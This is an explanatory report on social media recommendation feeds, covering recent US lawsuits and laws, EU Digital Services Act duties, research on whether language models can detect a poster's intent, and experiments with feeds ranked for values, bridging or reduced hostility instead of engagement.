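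EPIC (2026), a privacy group whose brief Davila quoted, faults platforms for the same indifference to content that helped to clear them in *Taamneh*. It calls adding features that maximise engagement a "content-agnostic, harmful choice" that companies knew was profitable for them and bad for users.

The order also creates a difficulty for the other side. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. A law firm argues in a note on Mondaq that a feed ought to qualify for that protection if it only mirrors users and carries no message of its own. If the feed is the company's own creation, Section 230 should protect it less but the First Amendment should protect it more. Companies want both protections, and their opponents want them to have neither. Davila's order didn't address Section 230.

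His ruling is preliminary, and he said further evidence could change the result. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal because they hadn't shown that complying would harm them irreparably. In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

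California has passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from January 2027, whatever their parents prefer. Meta, Google and TikTok sued again in November. On 3 December the state told a federal judge that it wouldn't delay the law voluntarily, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*.

### Los Angeles and New Mexico

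In 2026, courts in two states also held companies liable for harm to young users, on three different legal theories.

| Decision | Legal theory | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligent design by Meta and Google | $6 million |
| New Mexico jury, 24 March | Unfair, deceptive and unconscionable trade practices by Meta | $375 million |
| New Mexico judge, 6 August | Public nuisance created by Meta | $567 million |

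The Los Angeles case began in 2023, when a young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued over compulsive use of social media in childhood, which she said had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, half of the $6 million award was compensation and half was punitive damages, and Meta had to pay two-thirds of the total. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety. The jurors therefore had to find something worse than carelessness, though they didn't have to find that anyone wanted to hurt her.

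K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps rather than the posts. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Both companies said they would appeal.

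Masnick (2026), in *Mike Masnick's Techdirt Profile*, objects that the lawyers renamed editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and says that experts dispute the science behind the addiction claim. A jury's decision about one woman can't settle that dispute, because it concerns what happened to her, not what social media does to most people. Her approach also does little for people who object to what feeds promote. A case that has to ignore content can't rely on the fact that the content was a staged rescue, or a clip of a woman who never agreed to appear in it.

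New Mexico first argued that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young people. Meta's knowledge mattered to this claim because the state had to compare the company's public statements with its internal documents. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

The state then asked a judge, sitting without a jury, to declare Meta's platforms a public nuisance, a claim governments traditionally bring against people who block roads or pollute rivers. Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes him comparing the platforms to a factory whose smoke spoils the air for everyone, because the harm to children spreads beyond the platforms. A factory owner can be responsible for polluting the air without intending to. Public nuisance claims also suit harms spread too thinly for any one person to sue over. These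 could include the loss of trust that Benton describes, although no court has gone that far in these cases.

The $567 million includes $420 million for treatment. Biedscheid also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on contact from adults. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) adds that the obligations last five years and that Meta must report on its progress twice a year.

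But he refused to order changes to the algorithm itself. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't change it, or stop infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos. He also refused stricter age checks because of a 1998 federal law on children's privacy. The note on Mondaq interprets the same ruling to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect algorithms. The two accounts are compatible if Biedscheid thought that Meta could be liable for its design's effects but that he had no power to order a new design. Meta said it would appeal against both New Mexico decisions, which total $942 million, and the state's attorney general expects the appeals to take months or years.

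Meta has agreed to some changes that Biedscheid thought he couldn't impose. In August it settled with a group of states for up to $17.1 billion, according to the New York attorney general, or about $18 billion by Meta's count. Under the settlement, teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default. Users under 18 also get a default limit of two hours a day. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, and IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that neither has joined.

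Over 3,300 more cases were pending in California's state courts by June, and another 3,137 in a combined federal proceeding by August. Meta and TikTok tried to stop parts of the federal litigation with an early appeal, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed it on 10 August. *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* (Hamit, 2026) quotes the court's explanation that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". The companies can still rely on Section 230, but they may have to go through a trial first.

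### Europe's duty to look

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) makes large platforms responsible for assessing and reducing risks, whether or not there is a wrongdoer. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from the design of their services or the way people use them. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommendation software affects each risk, and Article 35 requires it to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks it finds. Because the assessment covers how people use the service, the company can't dismiss a risk on the grounds that users or authors cause it.

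These duties apply without proof that the company meant any harm, but fault still matters for punishment. Under Article 74, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if it breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". The intent or negligence must relate to the breach rather than the harm, so a company that meant no harm can still be fined for carelessly failing to assess whether it would cause any.

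The Act also has two rules about ranking. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and why some count more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This gives European adults an option close to the one SB 976 gives Californian parents for their children.

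The Commission has begun to apply these duties to addictive design. On 6 February 2026, according to PPC Land, it made a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act, naming infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the recommendation system. On 10 July it made similar preliminary findings against Meta, and said it expected the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default. These are two of the features that Biedscheid thought American law prevented him from changing. Both companies can still contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

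An American state would struggle to copy such a broad duty. California tried something similar in a separate law on design for children, which restricted uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child or not in children's best interests. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit found these terms too vague. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, explains that the court couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count. A law that limits a child to an hour a day is easier to follow, but it doesn't distinguish mathematics lessons from ragebait.

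Europe's broader wording also has a weakness: each company writes the first assessment of its own risks and has an interest in finding small ones. The Act requires independent auditors to check the assessment every year, but the company pays them. A duty to assess systemic risks also does little for one person in one video. Maree's distress in the food hall would matter under Article 34 mainly as an example, if a platform noticed that it regularly promoted videos of strangers who hadn't agreed to appear.

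## Can software tell why someone posted something?

Social media companies have rules that depend on what people mean by their posts. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy lets people repeat slurs or quote someone else's abuse to condemn it or report on it, provided that "the speaker's intention is clear". If it isn't clear, Meta may remove the post. Under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which covers mass killers among others, Meta removes posts by default when the intention is ambiguous. Fortune (2015) reported that Facebook already wanted people to "clearly indicate" when they were sharing hate speech to educate their friends.

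Companies have too many posts for people to read, so they rely on software to apply these rules. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) found that most detection software judged a short text on its own, although the rules of Twitter, Meta, Instagram and TikTok all mentioned intention. For example, the ToxicBert system detected a threat in a message whose writer promised to kill someone for leaving them the dishes again. Most people would take this as a joke between housemates, but it might be a real threat from a violent partner, and no one can tell which from the sentence alone.

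Part of the problem was the data the software learned from. Wang and her colleagues reviewed 42 English-language datasets of posts that people had labelled as abusive or harmless. The labelling instructions for 20 of them mentioned intent. In 15 of the 42, the labellers saw some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details of the account, and in 14 they had to say whom the post targeted. Only three datasets combined all three features. Of the 20 that mentioned intent, 12 provided no context, so the labellers had to guess the author's purpose from the text alone.

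The review also covered 168 papers on detecting abuse. Information about the user was the most common kind of extra evidence, but only 16 papers used it.

### What newer language models can do

Wang and colleagues also tried a few examples on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It changed its answer when they added context, while four older systems relied heavily on individual words. Language models have improved since, and Kath, Badhe and colleagues write in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) that these models can reason about the intent behind a post. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use one only for doubtful cases such as sarcasm.

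*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell someone using hateful words from someone quoting them to disagree. GPT-4 mistook quotation for use in 20 per cent of replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of replies to misinformation. When asked only whether the replies were themselves hateful or misinformation, it wrongly classified 9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10 per cent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Explaining the difference between use and quotation in the instructions reduced the errors.

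In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four newer models more directly whether a text's author had a harmful purpose, and told them not to count quotation, criticism or neutral reporting. The table shows how many of the texts with a harmful purpose each model found.

| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
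|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 25% | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Social media posts on sensitive subjects | 30% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| OpenAI's moderation examples | 80% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| Messages to chatbots | 16% | 73% | 72% | 87% |

GPT-5.2 missed two-thirds of the hostile comments in the first row, but 91 per cent of its answers for that row were correct because few of the comments were hostile. In the same row, it found 92 per cent of the comments marked unsafe by the dataset's original labels, which mix several kinds of harm. The smaller Llama and Qwen models found more of the hostile comments but raised more false alarms. When asked about offensive wording, all four models flagged many harmless comments, although they had been told to ignore mild, joking or quoted language.

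These percentages depend on labels that another model, GPT-4.1, helped to produce. It scored each text for features such as approval of harm and neutral reporting, and fixed thresholds turned the scores into a verdict. Five people with a background in language research checked the verdicts by judging 200 of the texts themselves. Their majority view on harmful purpose matched the verdict 84 per cent of the time, but any two of them agreed only 71 per cent of the time. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

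Progress on detecting sarcasm is similarly uneven. *RAM-SD* (2026) reports that language models perform best but are sensitive to the wording of their instructions and have trouble with cultural nuance. *Commander-GPT* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text and found that asking them to reason step by step helped little.

Extra context probably helps more than extra reasoning. *Context Matters* (2025) found that software detected abusive replies much better when it had information from the surrounding conversation, though most studies still looked at isolated posts. Kath and colleagues show that tone of voice matters too, since "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or abusive depending on how someone says it. They cite a system that analysed both voice and words and classified 92 per cent of short conversations correctly, compared with 86 and 88 per cent for two systems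 that used only the words.

### What evidence could a platform use?

A video of a stranger receiving cash, or of a puppy in a python's coils, may contain hardly any words. A caption saying "I just had to help" is weak evidence of motive, because a fraud can write it as easily as a kind person can. Wording that reveals an unkind motive is better evidence, such as a caption inviting viewers to laugh at the person in the video.

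The account's history is harder to fake. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly abuses people is more likely to mean it, and an account that posts a last-second rescue every day deserves more suspicion than one that has posted a single rescue in ten years. But an animal shelter may also post a rescue every day. A new account has no history, and a long record of honest videos doesn't guarantee that the next one is.

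Repetition is probably the most useful evidence that a rescue was staged. Lady Freethinker advises viewers to look for the same rescuer or the same animals in several videos, a rescuer who hides their face, and pages with many similar rescues but few updates on the animals. A coalition checklist on the press-release site Pressat also includes locations that keep reappearing. Software could compare thousands of videos for such matches, which no viewer has time to do. The matches would still need interpretation, because a real shelter films in its own yard and shows the same dog again after it recovers. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for videos that show the same kitten being found in two different ditches.

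A platform also has records of what it pays a creator, and it can detect links that ask for donations. The checklist includes appeals that use untraceable payment services as a warning sign. Income shows that a creator benefits from a video, but not that they made it for the money. A shelter needs donations too, whereas Kant's merchant was honest because it was good for business. Even a creator who hides a sponsor from viewers may still have wanted to help.

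Finally, a platform can ask users why they posted something. Meta began doing so after a dispute about a cartoon in which a character with a Turkish flag for a face hesitates between two buttons, one labelled with the claim that the Armenian genocide is a lie and the other with the claim that the Armenians deserved it. Meta removed the cartoon as hate speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, overturned the removal because a majority of members thought the cartoon condemned hatred. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, people who appeal against a removal have been able to explain their posts since August 2023 on Facebook and since November 2023 on Instagram. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the change with limiting the wrongful removal of satire.

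Appeals come only after a post has been taken down, but a platform could ask before publication whether the creator arranged the scene, whether the people in it agreed to appear, and whether anyone paid for it. A dishonest creator can lie, but the lie would be on record. Wang and colleagues point out that courts treat a signature as outward evidence that someone meant to enter a contract, without trying to read the signer's mind. An answer on an upload form could work similarly. If someone ticks "I did not arrange this rescue" and the same kitten appears in another rescue video, the platform has evidence that the creator lied. Asking "Did you do this out of kindness?" would be useless, because everyone would say yes and nobody could prove them wrong.

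### Why an accurate detector can still be mostly wrong

Suppose a platform has 100,000 rescue videos, of which 1,000 are staged, and a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 950 of the staged videos. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 genuine ones, which is 4,950 videos. Of the 5,900 it flags, the staged share is:

950 ÷ (950 + 4,950) = 16 per cent

About five out of six videos that the detector flags as staged show genuine rescues, because genuine rescues are so much more common than staged ones. That share falls quickly if staged videos make up more of what the detector examines.

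| Staged videos per 100,000 | Staged videos flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Staged share of flagged videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, and 95 per cent is higher than the results on hostile comments would suggest. But they show why a platform should first narrow the search, for example to accounts whose videos feature the same animals or locations as a video it already knows was staged.

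A second check also helps. If it too is right 95 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 900 staged and 250 genuine videos fail both checks, and the staged share of flagged videos rises to 78 per cent. The gain is smaller if both checks tend to flag shaky footage, because their mistakes then overlap.

The second check could be a person, who would have 5,900 videos to watch instead of 100,000. Software can also help decide which cases people see. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that return a choice with a confidence score instead of a written answer. In several tests, the scores from one model, Jev, were useful for choosing which decisions a person should review, although they didn't always match how often it was right. The other model's scores were less useful. Jev generally did better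 when the researchers showed it earlier decisions on similar posts.

Halving the exposure of flagged videos, instead of removing them, would be a milder penalty for each honest creator. But if the flagged videos would otherwise have had equal audiences, the genuine ones would still lose about five times as many views in total as the staged ones. A lighter penalty reduces the harm to honest creators and the effect on dishonest ones in the same proportion.

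### Objections to judging intentions

The platform would be treating the people who posted the 4,950 genuine videos as possible animal abusers. Appeals can correct some of these mistakes, but Facebook and Instagram received more than 7.3 million appeals of all kinds in February 2024, too many for anyone to look closely at each one. Platforms also have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta treat an unclear attack as aimed at a whole protected group unless the author had explicitly qualified it, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised as an assumption of ill intent. The objection is fair when a platform punishes people for ambiguity, but weaker when it only declines to recommend a post to strangers.

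Doing nothing also hurts honest people. LA County Animal Care, which runs public shelters, warns that fake AI images of shelter animals can make people sceptical of genuine appeals. Its staff have to answer calls and emails about animals that may not exist.

Another objection is that people would learn to fake sincerity. If a feed gave extra reach to creators who seemed selfless, those who wanted views would learn which signs the software used to judge selflessness, and might start hiding the camera or saying that they had nearly decided not to post. By Goodhart's law, the signs of a good motive would become less reliable once they were rewarded. People can also evade detectors of staged rescues. Asia for Animals reports that platforms' existing measures seem to miss much of the growing variety of such videos. A detector that looks for repeated animals might lead abusers to use more animals,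 or to generate them with AI, which would not harm real animals.

Getting better evidence of motive also requires closer surveillance. The research that Wang and colleagues reviewed used people's locations, social connections, past activity and personality traits. Private messages would reveal more, since a creator might tell a friend that a homeless man was "good content". Platforms already use much of people's behaviour to predict what they will click on. Using it to judge their character would go further, and people would find it hard to challenge a mistake without disclosing more of their private lives.

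Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the slur reclaimed by Black communities, nearly every score was below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots.

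Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use helped some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved the most after the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language was allowed. But it also became more lenient towards hostile posts, so it had not learned to tell the two apart. Most of these models are now old, and 300 posts is a small sample. The community members also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A real platform would have to find that out, which raises the surveillance problem again.

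Charity videos could raise the same difficulty. People differ in how openly they show gratitude or grief, and a detector trained mostly on American videos might wrongly classify unfamiliar expressions of these emotions as acting.

### Catching deceit or rewarding kindness

These objections apply more strongly to a platform that tries to identify good motives and give them more exposure than to one that tries to detect deliberate deception or harm. Detecting deliberate deception or harm is feasible in some cases, if people review what the software finds, but nothing in the evidence suggests that software can identify good motives.

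The main difference is whether anyone can check the answer. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires somebody to know the right answers for a sample of videos. A vet, a second recording or a police investigation can sometimes establish that a rescuer drugged a cat. No comparable source can establish whether a man gave away $400 out of pity or for followers, and he may have had both motives or be unsure himself. Labellers could give their impressions, but software trained on those would learn which people look kind. The annotators in Zhang's study often disagreed even about whether a written text had a harmful purpose, which is probably an easier question.

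Hostile posts fall between these cases. Software can often recognise an open threat or a plainly worded condemnation, and the surrounding conversation helps it recognise less obvious hostility. But a platform that relied on a model like GPT-5.2 to find hostile purposes in comments would miss most of them. Searching only for offensive words would lead the platform to punish people for quoting or joking.

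A moderator can enforce YouTube's ban on staged rescues by establishing what the creator did, without knowing whether the creator wanted money, fame or attention for animals. Intention still matters, but the moderator can infer it from the act because staging a rescue is always deliberate. YouTube also has a rule that depends on disclosure, which restricts dramatised footage of banned material if viewers don't get enough context to know that it is dramatised.

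Rules like these leave out much of what people mean by ethical intention. They don't help a modest giver's video compete with a vain giver's. But they can cover some conduct that is wrong whatever the motive. If TikTok had required Harrison Pawluk to show that Maree had agreed to appear in his video, it could have kept the clip out of its feeds without deciding whether his intentions were as good as he claimed.

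## What happens when a feed ranks for something other than engagement?

A platform that can't tell why people post can still change what its ranking rewards. Researchers have tested feeds that favour values the viewer has chosen, give less prominence to the most extreme accounts, or promote posts that people on both sides of politics can accept. Most of these tests used reranking, which takes the posts a platform has already selected and reorders them to serve a different objective. A browser extension can do this without the platform's help by intercepting the posts before they appear and sending them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order.

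These feeds rank a post by what it expresses, how it is likely to affect viewers, or how extreme the account behind it is. None of them measures the author's intentions.

| What the feed favours | Who tested it | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the viewer holds or chooses | 391 X users, comparing feeds | People could usually recognise the feed | Not measured |
| Less extreme accounts | 2,000 Bluesky users, eight weeks | Less outrage, more enjoyment | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
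| Less partisan hostility | 1,256 X users, ten days | Warmer feelings towards the other party | Slightly less time on X |
| Constructive posts, or more news | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months | Slightly less polarization | Slightly worse experiences, less time on two platforms |
| Relevance without extremism | Recorded viewing by 97 YouTube users | Fewer extreme videos near the top | Some loss of relevance |

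### Sliders for values

In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, X users could set their own ranking weights. The researchers gave them 19 sliders, one for each value in Schwartz's scheme, which Epstein and colleagues had also used. GPT-4o marks each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. A slider gives that value a weight between −1 and 1:

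Score = (weight of value 1 × mark for value 1) + (weight of value 2 × mark for value 2) + …

This formula has the same form as X's, but it weights values instead of predicted actions. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post about nursing a sick neighbour that is rated 5 for caring and 0 for wealth would score 5. A charity video that shows a wad of cash might be rated 5 for caring and 4 for wealth, and would then score 3. A staged puppy rescue would probably also score well, because it looks like caring.

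GPT-4o's marks seem reasonable. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled, its marks differed from the average human mark by 0.95 points, while a typical labeller differed from the average of the other labellers by 1.07 points.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed was in X's order and the other favoured a single value that the person held strongly. People identified the feed with more of that value 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 90 per cent of the time for caring, but 47 per cent for avoiding upsetting people.

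In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who moved more than one. The rate seemed to level off after that. The overall decline with each extra slider was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison between one slider and several. Still, it makes sense that a mixture of values is harder to recognise than a single one.

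For the 47 people who could use every slider, Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors compared the new order with X's order using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 like the correlations in Epstein's study. The average was 0.06, and individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. They conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see, which goes too far because a random shuffle would also average about zero. X had also chosen every post in the test, and its selection could suit users even if its order doesn't.

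The content of the feeds is better evidence. Posts expressing pleasure and novelty were the most prominent in X's ranking. When people set the sliders, posts about the welfare of others gained about three and a half times as much prominence as posts about success, power, wealth and reputation. But the experiment didn't last long enough to show whether people would use such a feed or be glad of it.

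### Turning down the loudest accounts

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could test a ranking they fully controlled. William Brady, who also led the Twitter study of outrage, and his colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users.

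Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a lower figure, 57 per cent, for political posts after the election. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party. People with the diversified feed saw less outrage and fewer toxic posts than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

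Both accounts report that the engagement feed made people worse at judging how acceptable their network found toxic posts, but they contradict each other about the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found the posts, which would make the network seem more tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, and there Brady suggests that people saw the fights around toxic posts and inferred that others disapproved.

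They also differ on how the diversified feed worked. Kellogg Insight says the feed made no decisions about content and only reduced the visibility of overactive, extreme accounts. Northwestern says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Kellogg Insight is right, a platform could reduce outrage just by giving its users a more equal voice, but if Northwestern is right, some of the reduction came from filtering out toxic posts.

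The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study interacted with the most divisive posts. A small group can therefore supply the engagement that pushes such posts into everyone else's feeds. Bluesky's users lean left, so results might differ on a platform with more conservatives. People also had a good experience with the chronological feed, so some of the benefit may come from dropping engagement-based ranking rather than from the new design.

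### Moving hostile posts down

An experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, targeted hostile political posts directly. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how a language model checked political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts people saw before the feeds changed met this standard.

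The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds changed after the third day. For one group, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a comparison group did. For another, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure to such posts by 23 per cent.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years' rise in American polarization. The 2.1-degree estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), but the two groups moved in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

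In questions shown within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported anger and sadness 4 or 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported similar increases. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

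The preprint found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Reports on the published version describe a small loss. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, while ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A ten-day study can easily miss a loss of that size, but X would care about it across hundreds of millions of users.

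### Posts that both sides approve of

Removing hostile posts doesn't say what should replace them. One answer is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people approve of across a divide, such as that between Republicans and Democrats. Suppose half of a post's viewers belong to each party. A jibe at the Democrats would get a like from 50 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats. A report on a repaired bridge would get one from 25 per cent of each. An engagement ranking averages the two groups and prefers the jibe, by 27 per cent to 25. A simple bridging score multiplies them instead:

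Jibe: 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02

Repaired bridge: 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

The post about the repaired bridge now scores three times as high as the jibe, because strong approval from one side can't make up for a lack of approval from the other.

X uses a version of bridging in Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts and the software favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook, in a 2020 study of how to rank comments, found that content tended to be of much higher quality when politically diverse people engaged with it. But bridging doesn't measure whether an act is good, so a staged puppy rescue could score very well if Republicans and Democrats are equally fond of puppies.

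The largest test of such ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for alternative ranking systems. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report results from 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, each person saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

| Alternative | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
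|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should value | Not significant |
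| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Polarization here means how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other's. It fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. The gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, about as much as it had recently grown in two and a half years in the United States. The study had ten main outcomes, so one of them could have crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. That is less likely because all five estimates showed a decrease and their average was close to Piccardi's. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

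The results support bridging less clearly than the alternatives' names suggest. Only Diverse Approval was designed to select posts that both parties would approve of, using a language model's predictions rather than real reactions. The two alternatives called "bridging" rewarded a constructive style, which partisan posts can also have. The significant reductions came from adding news and from combining constructive posts with less outrage. But the study didn't find reliable differences among the five alternatives, so it doesn't show that cross-party approval is useless as a criterion.

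People with the new feeds spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Someone who used all three would spend 15 seconds less per day in total. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic costs need not prevent healthier ranking. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that use still fell on two of the three platforms, and speculates that it rose on X because X had become so infuriating that people found the new feeds a relief, though nobody has tested that explanation.

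People also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Combining constructive posts with less outrage did not have this drawback. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and creators had no reason to adapt to a few thousand altered feeds. The effects could therefore be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, although creators might learn to fake a constructive tone.

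### Giving a language model instructions

Many of these systems used a language model to label posts and a formula to rank them. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that did the ranking themselves. The researchers gave three models summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of the videos YouTube recommended next, then asked the models to reorder the recommendations. The test covered 9,848 short stretches of recorded viewing by 97 American adults.

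When the models were told only to match the person's history well, their lists became more relevant but less politically varied. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. The third, given the same instructions, did not. It also refused openly partisan requests most often, so safeguards from its earlier training may have carried over.

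The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme material. All three models promoted much less such material. Their lists were less relevant than those made without these instructions, but still more relevant than YouTube's original order. A platform could apparently promote less of this material and still make its feed more relevant, because its existing order was not the most relevant one possible.

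Nobody watched the reordered videos, so the study could not measure whether people would have clicked on them or come back the next day. The labels were also uncertain. Human judges agreed with the software on only 62 per cent of the videos it labelled conspiratorial or extreme, and they often disagreed with each other. A platform that relied on such labels would demote many legitimate videos.

### Asking viewers what was worthwhile

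Platforms have also looked for objectives other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 18 participants, many from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the viewer's time. Since only a few people see each survey, a platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, then adds the prediction to its ranking formula.

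One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of only 0.2 with people's actual answers. In the earlier bell-curve example for Goodhart's law, picking the top 1 per cent of posts by such a score would give posts about half a standard deviation better than average, which is still useful if ranking by engagement does worse.

The wording of survey questions also makes a large difference. People rarely give a rating below 4 out of 5, so YouTube has offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

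Surveys about a platform as a whole are less useful for choosing a ranking. When Facebook tested its "meaningful social interactions" change in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

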